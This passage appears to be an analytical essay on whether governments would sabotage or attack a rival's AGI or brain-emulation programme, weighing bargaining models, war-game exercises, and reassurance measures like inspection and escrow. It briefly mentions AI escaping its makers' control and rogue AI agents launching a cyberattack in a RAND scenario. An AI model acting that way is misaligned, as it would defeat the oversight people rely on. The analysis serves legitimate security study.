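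A government would need much less conviction to try sabotage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, who also co-wrote the RAND critique of MAIM, points out that some ways of attacking AI need very little investment. A government then has little reason to hold back even if success is very unlikely. In the earlier bargaining example, a delay of two periods was worth 0.95 to the rival. With a one-in-ten chance of success, an attempt is worth about 0.1, so the rival would still try if it expected to lose less than that by trying.

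Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than the technology's actual pace. He adds that Chinese leaders might not want to stop the United States. They might let it reach AGI first, steal what they can, and count on being better at using the technology. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, since American laboratories probably cannot keep its spies out. But he notes that doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. China could therefore know a great deal about an American project and still see no reason to attack it.

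Governments would probably be more sceptical of emulation than they are of AI. Ministers have used chatbots, but nobody has talked to an emulation, and the best-publicised success so far, the "uploaded" fly, was exaggerated. If a rival government learned that the leader had bought thousands of microscopes, it might assume they were for medical research. Its doubts would be strongest before and during the scan, when an attack would delay the leader most. A working emulation would end those doubts, but by then the leader could have copies of the scan in several places.

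On the other hand, the threat from emulation is easy to explain. A president only has to imagine a thousand copies of the enemy's best missile designer, whereas fearing superintelligence requires accepting a theory about machines improving themselves. A convincing emulation of a mouse brain might therefore change minds in a defence ministry faster than a rising score on an AI test.

Clark concludes from the paper that if attacks become more likely when leaders understand how powerful AI could be, people who explain this to them may be making the world more dangerous. Keeping leaders ignorant seems a poor solution, because somebody will tell them eventually, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. Anyone who briefed a government on the military uses of emulation would face the same problem.

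In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a government races to superintelligence because it assumes that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. A rival that shares these assumptions has every reason to fear the winner. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the reasons for racing also imply a greater risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy at home.

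This argument describes what follows if governments hold these beliefs. It does not conflict with Burdette and Demelash's low estimate, because they doubt that governments will hold all of the beliefs firmly enough. As advice to the leader in the race, the argument is sound on its own terms, since a leader that is sure of winning a decisive advantage cannot consistently assume that its rivals will do nothing.

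The trap applies less well to emulation because the leader might not be racing. It could fund brain scanning for medicine, think the military uses far-fetched, and not realize that its rival feels threatened. It would then see no reason to watch for signs of an attack or to reassure the rival.

### Attacking to keep a monopoly

The four variables suggest why a state with AGI would be more likely to attack than a state behind it. It would know what the technology could do, while its rival would have only a forecast. The leading state's new weapons might also make an attack more likely to succeed and limit the victim's retaliation. A state that is behind would be attacking a stronger enemy, and could choose to copy its technology instead.

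Extending the earlier bargaining example shows how large the difference might be. A state that expected its chance of winning a war to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 would attack as long as the war cost it less than 4 of the 10 units at stake. Suppose instead that a leader already has the technology and would win with a chance of 0.9, but expects its rival to draw even in the next period. A war now is worth 9 to the leader, less the cost. If it waits, it gets at most the whole stake for one period, worth 1, and then only what it could secure by fighting on even terms. If war costs 2, fighting now is worth 7 and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, where 0.9 is the discount on future periods. The leader would still attack if the war cost it up to 8.

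A twofold difference in the losses a state would accept from war is large, but it depends on the invented odds and assumes that the leader could fight at those odds. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post, compares a dominant power whose challenger is about to develop AGI with the United States before the first Soviet bomb. The post argues that a dominant power today would have even less reason to strike than the United States had then, because its challengers may already have nuclear weapons. By that reasoning, the danger is mainly to states without nuclear weapons.

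A leader with working emulations would have a further advantage in choosing when to attack. Having already scanned a brain, it would know how many microscopes the job takes, how long it lasts and which purchases reveal it. It could therefore make a good estimate of whether a rival's scan was nearly done by looking at the rival's hall of microscopes, while a government without that experience could only guess.

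The first emulations, however, would be too few to be worth a war. The motive for attacking would grow as copies became cheaper, but the rival would also have more time to steal the emulation file. After a theft, bombing the rival's scanning hall would not restore the leader's monopoly. The leader would have to attack the rival's data centres, or have its emulated programmers break into them and corrupt the software running there. This kind of sabotage seems the most likely form of attack to preserve a monopoly, since the leader would have plenty of cheap, skilled labour for it.

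### Nuclear weapons and the fear of losing them

James Fearon's 1995 article explained how expected shifts in power cause wars. In his essay in the RAND volume, he doubts that AGI would cause a large enough shift between nuclear powers to give a rival much to fear. A state that can destroy some of an attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, whatever weapons the attacker has. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a minuscule economy by comparison, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

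To undo nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse. If it needed 3,000 steps and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, all of them would succeed only about one time in twenty. The defender could make the strike harder with decoys or, in a suggestion that Fearon passes on, by moving missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy vessel could follow. Even if a missile shield were perfect, a state could smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities.

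Fearon also objects to arguments that allow AGI any power consistent with physics. He calls this Calvinball, after the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI might do anything, he says, the only rational course would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, immediately.

Fearon's argument applies at least as strongly to emulation. Emulated scientists would think like the people they were copied from, only faster and in greater numbers, so there is no need to imagine unknown powers. He also notes that turning a brilliant weapon design into a working force takes thousands of decisions among people who want different things, and faster designers would do little to speed up that process.

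If he is right, the other nuclear powers are the states best able to attack an American or Chinese emulation programme, but they have the least need to. States without nuclear weapons have much more to fear but could do the programme little harm, except by sabotage. This is one of the better reasons to think an open preventive attack is unlikely.

Fearon's reasoning is about what AGI could do, but leaders act on what they think it could do. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser who wrote another essay in the same volume, warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even from a leader who believes it might work. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. He also expects states whose forces look vulnerable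 to build more weapons and change how they control them, which would be dangerous in itself.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite Fearon's argument but reply that, in a crisis, unjustified fears of a first strike could still make states quick to fire. A race would also make the balance of power hard to judge, because AI capability can't be counted as missiles can and existing tests of it are imprecise. A secret cyberattack might also leave one side weaker than it knew. Two governments could therefore each believe they were ahead and go to war expecting to win.

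A race might also lead governments to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think weaker states that are losing ground could find this tempting, and they mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automation. They also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argues that an AI programmed to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

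Some of these dangers would be smaller with emulation. Payne's objection would not apply to an emulated adviser, which would understand an opponent's fears about as well as the person it was copied from. Outsiders could also measure emulations more easily than AI. A rival that knew how many chips the leader had set aside for them could work out roughly how many emulated researchers those chips could run, and it knows what that many researchers can achieve. But the rival would also know that its estimate would be wrong if the leader had secretly made its software ten or a hundred times more efficient.

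This suggests that an emulation programme would be in most danger during a crisis about something else. Mueller notes that AI facilities could become targets in a war over Taiwan that neither side started because of AI. A scanning hall could become a target in the same way. A government already at war could attack the hall without holding the five beliefs, because it would have taken on most of the harm of fighting before it decided to do so.

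### Whether a faster race would be safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, who earlier studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, thinks the danger lies in the years before AGI arrives. In her essay for the RAND volume, she argues that states miscalculate when they cannot tell what a rival has or intends, and that a long period of uncertainty gives them more chances to do so. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks fast progress that governments could observe would be safer, and that AGI might then help leaders foresee how a crisis would unfold.

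Brundage disagrees because he expects a fast race to make companies and governments cut corners on safety, and thinks the pace of change would itself make international crises likely. The bargaining models give a second reason for doubt, because in them a sudden shift in power is more dangerous than a gradual one of the same size. Kreps assumes that governments can see enough of one another's progress to keep their expectations up to date. Her argument seems to depend more on that assumption than on speed, and a race that was both fast and secret would be bad by everyone's account. Her historical example supports both sides, since those seventeen years produced alarming crises but neither superpower launched a preventive war.

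If emulation is decades away, as people in the field expect, there would be an unusually long period of uncertainty about what it could do. For most of that time the uncertainty would do little harm, because governments would not fight over a technology they were ignoring. The risky period would begin when some government took emulation seriously, perhaps after the first mouse emulation, and end when everyone knew what a human emulation could do. Kreps's argument is a reason to want that period to be short and transparent.

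### Sabotage as the stable outcome of a game

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Economic growth is highest if the two cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other, and neither would gain by changing its strategy alone.

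To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each side gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 1 instead of 3.

Root then adds weapons that a breakthrough might suddenly provide, repeated rounds of play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the competition worse. This is surprising for repeated play, which in many games helps players cooperate because they can punish cheating later. Repetition may not help here because a lead won in one round carries over to the next, leaving the loser less able to punish cheating.

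Only one of Root's additions works the other way. The two states may find conditions for cooperation if shared risks build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation or AI that does not do what its makers want. In the numerical example, suppose each side loses 2 to these risks unless both cooperate. A lone saboteur now gets 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, so neither side has a reason to cheat on a partner it expects to cooperate. But if each expects the other to sabotage, sabotage is still the better choice, because it yields −1 and holding back yields −2. The outcome therefore depends on what each state expects the other to do.

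Emulation would pose less of this shared danger, because copies of trusted people are less likely than a superintelligence to escape everyone's control. The two states' interests would then be closer to those in Root's first game. Both might still worry about terrorists or criminals stealing emulations, but that is a weaker reason to cooperate than the prospect of both losing control of the world.

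The games show which choices follow from given payoffs, but not whether real governments have those payoffs. The United States and China already spy on each other and restrict each other's trade, so it is easy to believe they would sabotage each other at the lowest levels of escalation. That is little evidence of whether they would escalate further.

### What people recommended in exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised an imaginary American president at a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. They first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, they learned that a leading American company had crossed a threshold that it claimed amounted to AGI and was asking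 for direct government support.

Participants who thought the first state with AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. How seriously participants considered steps that might destabilise relations with China also depended on their view of that advantage. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress or speed up America's, while those who put safety first were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

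This agrees with what Burdette and Demelash say about leaders' beliefs, and it comes from people arguing under some pressure rather than from theory. But countering China's progress covers much more than attacking it, including export controls and espionage.

The participants also spent effort judging whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company really had AGI, questions that a scenario can easily skip. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. This kind of delay may be the most realistic part of the exercise. Officials who are still checking a claim are not yet planning a strike, although by Burdette and Demelash's reasoning a confident answer could be more dangerous than doubt.

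Another exercise shows how economic pressure can raise the risk of military conflict. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session of the game Intelligence Rising, played in Paris by twelve people, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the team playing the United States had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told them that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

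The American players chose the embargo themselves, which is some evidence of what such people find natural. But the moderator introduced the higher risk of invasion, so it shows only what the moderator thinks plausible. Any exercise mixes players' choices with a moderator's judgements. Players also know that nobody will die and that the game will end that afternoon, and they expect something to happen because the organisers invited them. A few sessions with dozens of people cannot show how often a real cabinet would attack, though they can reveal options and confusions that an analyst working alone would miss.

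Another scenario in the same RAND series, described in the *Infinite Potential* report on a "robot insurgency", had a simulated committee of the president's senior security advisers respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the committee's main needs was to establish who or what was responsible, because that would shape how other countries reacted. A government that found its scan data corrupted would first have to work out whether anyone had attacked it.

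None of these exercises involved emulation, and simply swapping the technology would make them misleading. Two Moonshots opens with an intelligence report containing the rival's goal, budget and deadline. With emulation, most of the difficulty would be working out the goal. A fairer test would show players what a rival would see, such as large orders for microscopes, a few neuroscientists who have stopped publishing, and a medical institute with unusually good security. Many teams would probably do nothing, and organisers could vary the clues to learn what alarms them. A second version could put the players in charge of the only state with working emulations and give them the same clues about another state's programme. If Burdette and Demelash's finding carries over, those players would be quicker to recommend an attack.

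## Inspection, restraint and reassurance as alternatives to threats

A rival attacks because it fears what the leading state will do later, so the leading state could try to reduce that fear. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 take this approach to AI. Applying them to brain emulation is an inference.

### Surviving a rival's breakthrough

Mazarr objects that MAIM makes striking first a policy, and proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind, and make its data centres and society harder to disrupt. Mazarr concedes that the promises would count for little on their own, because the two governments trust each other too little. He relies more on each side's confidence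 that it could absorb an attack and still retaliate.

Each government would have to find out who was behind any sabotage and how close the other was to superintelligence. Misjudging the other's progress would matter less if AI advanced gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. He accepts that a single profound threshold could change this, but thinks neither government currently expects one. American officials assume they can stay ahead, and Chinese experts mostly see a slow contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

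Emulation might create such a threshold if scanning or cell models were the last part to be ready. Mazarr's plan would suit emulation better if cheap computing were the last part.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down. They model this strategy on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

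This strategy needs no treaty or inspectors, and it reduces the shift in power that causes the commitment problem. In the earlier bargaining example, the rival had no reason to attack if it expected to keep at least a 42 per cent chance of winning a later war. A state that could protect its submarines, warheads and computers well enough against the leader's future weapons would not have to trust the leader's promises. But its engineers would have to keep up with emulated designers who might work far faster. A poor state probably could not, and even a rich one might not know which weapons to prepare for.

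### Promises from a state that no longer needs to keep them

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, start from the fear that a state with powerful AI would "trample" other countries, meaning threaten their survival. They ask how the United States could show that it would not do this even if it could. One difficulty they identify is that a promise made while other states can punish a breach may mean little once they no longer can. Another is that a government's aims can change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

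In their model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. In the bargaining example, a leader that abandoned an even split would gain 5, so the penalty would have to be at least 5, which is the leader's whole share under the split. A sacrifice made in advance, which is the same whether or not the state later keeps its promise, doesn't show that the state is peaceful, because an aggressive state would make it too. An aggressive state would even gain more than a peaceful one from calming its rivals for a few years. Public disgrace is a real penalty, but probably too small to deter a state that no longer depends on others.

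Patell and Guest therefore consider stronger devices, which they call speculative:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy them. Rivals would have to check that the deposit was large enough to matter, but AI-driven growth might make it trivial, or the United States might take the chips back by force.
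- **Active shields.** Some weapons would fire only in response to an attack, or would disable themselves on entering another country's airspace. Rivals would have to confirm that nobody could remove or fool the locks and that the United States had few weapons without them.
- **Automatic degradation.** If the United States struck first, important assets of its own would shut down. A false alarm could be disastrous, and an enemy might try to cause one.

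The United States could also promise that its AI systems would never help to dominate anyone. To trust that promise, rivals would need to know that the systems they could see were harmless and that there were no hidden ones. Even then, a weapon that an AI had helped to invent would still work without the AI. Likewise, a missile designed by emulated engineers would remain after the leading state had deleted every copy of them.

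Partial reassurance can be enough, though. Patell and Guest note that rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would use it against them. Suppose that in the bargaining example the rival keeps half of the stake if the leader shows restraint, and otherwise loses everything from the next period. The rival then prefers to wait if it thinks the chance of losing everything is below about 44 per cent. If it thought each of the three conditions was 80 per cent likely, independently of the others, that chance would be 51 per cent and it would attack. If reassurance lowered only the last condition to 60 per cent, the chance would fall to 38 per cent and the rival would wait.

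A temporary guarantee can also prevent the war. If the leader could bind itself to an even split for nine periods, this would be worth slightly more to the rival than the 3 it could get by fighting. If the leader gave up the whole stake, four periods would be enough. A temporary guarantee would not solve the commitment problem, because when it ended the rival would be too weak to fight and would lose its share, unless it had caught up in the meantime.

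### Why inspectors could visit reactors

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why ordinary arms control would be so hard for AI. Nuclear energy is a separate industry, so an inspector in a power station learns little about the host's tanks and aircraft. But AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, and its military and civilian forms look nearly the same. Inspectors who saw enough to verify a limit would also see industrial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of traits the "dead zone" of arms control.

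They propose an "AI cartel" instead, in which the leading states and companies would make military AI recognisable. Members might put verifiable watermarks in military systems or run them on separate hardware, with regular audits to check compliance. Countries that wanted advanced military AI from members would have to accept the same rules. Companies might join to keep government customers, much as American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention when staying outside could have cost them $600 million a year.

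Vaynman and Volpe say in a footnote that the cartel could work only if a cheat could not keep a secret lead for long or gain much from it, and if the first state to reach AGI would not get a massive opportunity to eliminate its adversaries. These conditions exclude the situation in which a preventive attack is most tempting. The cartel could therefore calm a moderately worrying competition, but it would help little if one state was about to dominate the rest.

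Brain scanning lies mostly outside the dead zone. A hall of microscopes has little to do with a country's air defences, and inspectors could learn something useful there without reading any data. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforcing a 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent physical test yet. For brain scanning, inspectors could probably test a small tissue sample to tell a human brain from a mouse's. A treaty might let each country scan up to ten cubic centimetres of human brain for medicine, which is about a hundredth of a brain and ten thousand times the volume of the largest detailed map so far. Inspectors would check the limit by adding up the samples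 from every declared site.

Inspectors could still miss a hidden site, and 1,600 microscopes spread over ten institutes might be easy to hide. Once a scan existed, inspectors would have to look for emulations running in data centres, where Vaynman and Volpe's objection applies in full. An emulation's chips have to exchange results thousands of times for each second of brain activity they simulate, which might produce a recognisable pattern of network traffic. Nobody has shown that an outsider could detect this pattern, and the leader could disguise it. A limit on the number of chips in one place would be easier to verify, but AI companies would resist it.

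### A list of targets

Inspection can make an attack less likely by showing that a programme is harmless. But Mueller warns that openness about a technology also tends to make rivals better able to attack it.

Inspection can help a rival plan an attack, and how much it helps depends on what the rival already knew. Satellites can see a single enormous scanning hall, so its owner gives away little by letting inspectors in. If the programme is instead spread across ten ordinary-looking institutes, a rival with an even chance of finding each one has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding them all. An inspectors' register would list all ten. The state with the best-hidden programme therefore has the most to lose from inspection, even though its programme is the one rivals most need to see.

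Inspections could also help a rival time an attack. In the earlier example of a ten-year scan at one site, an open attack was worthwhile only in the last three and a half years. A rival without inspectors might not recognise those years, but with regular visits it would know almost exactly how much tissue remained to be scanned.

Inspection would work better with a ban on whole-brain scans than with a promise of openness. Under a ban, the inspected laboratories would be doing permitted work, so a rival would have little reason to bomb them. If states allowed the scans and only monitored them, inspectors would be keeping a rival informed about the project it feared most. However, a ban would also stop medical research that many people might want.

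A leader could let inspectors in and keep encrypted copies of the images elsewhere, so a raid would achieve less. But the rival may have accepted the arrangement because it could still destroy the project. As Mueller puts it, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." An international body could report whether each site had kept within the limit without revealing its location. Governments would then have to trust the body's staff, some of whom might be spies.

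Iran is a discouraging example for any state considering whether to accept inspections. Israel and the United States bombed enrichment plants that international inspectors knew well. The inspections may not have helped the attackers much, since intelligence services had studied the plants for years. But a government deciding whether to declare its brain-scanning sites would probably remember that Iran's declared plants were attacked.

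### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In late September 2026 the United States and China announced that they had set up a dialogue on AI. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's name for AI in general, and China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". Both governments described an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

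On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Trump announced "joint guardrails" but, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), gave no details of what they would contain or how they would apply.

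None of these announcements provides for inspection or limits what either state may build. They resemble what Fujimoto and Benz call confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. A government that found its emulation scan data corrupted could still use the incident channel to ask the other side about it before retaliating, although a saboteur would presumably lie. The channel would be more useful for accidents, such as a fire that looked like arson.

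Competition between the US and China has continued. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. Both policies would make the escrow arrangement harder, since it requires American chips to be located abroad and their owners to be able to use them remotely.

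### Sharing the scan, the methods or the work

**A joint scanning project** could keep one state from getting ahead. Two states could each scan alternate slabs of the same brain and exchange the images slab by slab. Neither could build an emulation from half a brain, so a partner that quit early would lose what it had paid for. If the slabs were thin, a state slightly ahead in the exchange would gain almost nothing.

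The partners would have to verify that the images were genuine and that neither was secretly scanning a second brain. Secret scanning would be much harder to rule out, because each partner would learn from the project how to scan a brain alone. They might also quarrel over whose brain to scan. Once both had the complete scan, the one with more chips could run more copies. A joint project could therefore keep either state from gaining a sudden lead through scanning, but they would still race to build data centres. That race would be slower and easier to watch, and so safer if the bargaining models are right.

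Mueller suggests that even a multinational AI project without China might reassure Beijing, if China expected America's allies to restrain Washington. A joint European and American brain emulation project might do the same, but only if the allies could stop the United States from using the scan on its own.

**Open publication**, unlike a promise, is irreversible. A leader that published its cell models would permanently give up its lead in that part of the work. Eckersley and Sandberg's worry about insecure computers still applies, and publishing a scan would also give criminals a copy of a particular person. Rivals could never verify that the leader had published everything. Its emulations might also secretly improve the models a week later, so the leader would have to keep publishing for as long as the research continued.

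**Shared access** to emulations run by the leader would last only as long as the leader allowed it. The leader could partly solve this through escrow, by running the shared emulations in a third country that had agreed to keep them going. A thousand copies, each needing about $1.4 billion of data centre, would amount to a deposit of about $1.4 trillion. The deposit would be enormous at first, but replacing the copies would cost less as emulation became cheaper, which is when the leader would be most tempted to break its word.

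The third country would also need the keys to the encrypted emulations, because otherwise the leader could shut them down remotely. But with the keys, it could copy the emulations or sell them to the rival.

All of these arrangements would require the leading state's government to have authority over everyone doing the work. A private charity might be scanning brains without official help, and the rival might not believe that it was acting alone. Patell and Guest report that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

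### Whether reassurance needs a threat behind it

A defender of threats can reply that all these measures depend on threats. A leading state has little reason to admit inspectors or share its scan if its rivals can't stop it. Similarly, MAIM's proponents expect the threat of sabotage to lead to inspections. Mueller is less enthusiastic about MAIM. He accepts that being vulnerable to punishment can reassure rivals, but only if they believe the punishment would be severe enough. Patell and Guest's escrow is also a form of agreed punishment.

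A promise nobody can enforce will not reassure a frightened government, but that government could threaten to retaliate if the leader attacked or tried to disarm it, without threatening the laboratory. Nuclear powers already make threats of this kind. It is easier to tell whether a state has invaded or struck submarines than to tell how far work in a data centre has progressed. Unlike a threat against research, such a threat also gives the leader no reason to hide the microscopes it uses for brain scanning.

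Such threats protect the rival against invasion much better than against slow pressure on its trade or its allies. They also work only while the rival's weapons could survive an attack, and rivals would fear emulation most if it seemed likely to make those weapons vulnerable. Spending on decoys and harder-to-find submarines would therefore probably reduce a nuclear-armed rival's temptation to attack more than any promise the leader could make. A country without nuclear weapons has no comparable remedy and would depend on allies, or on holding something the leader could not easily replace.
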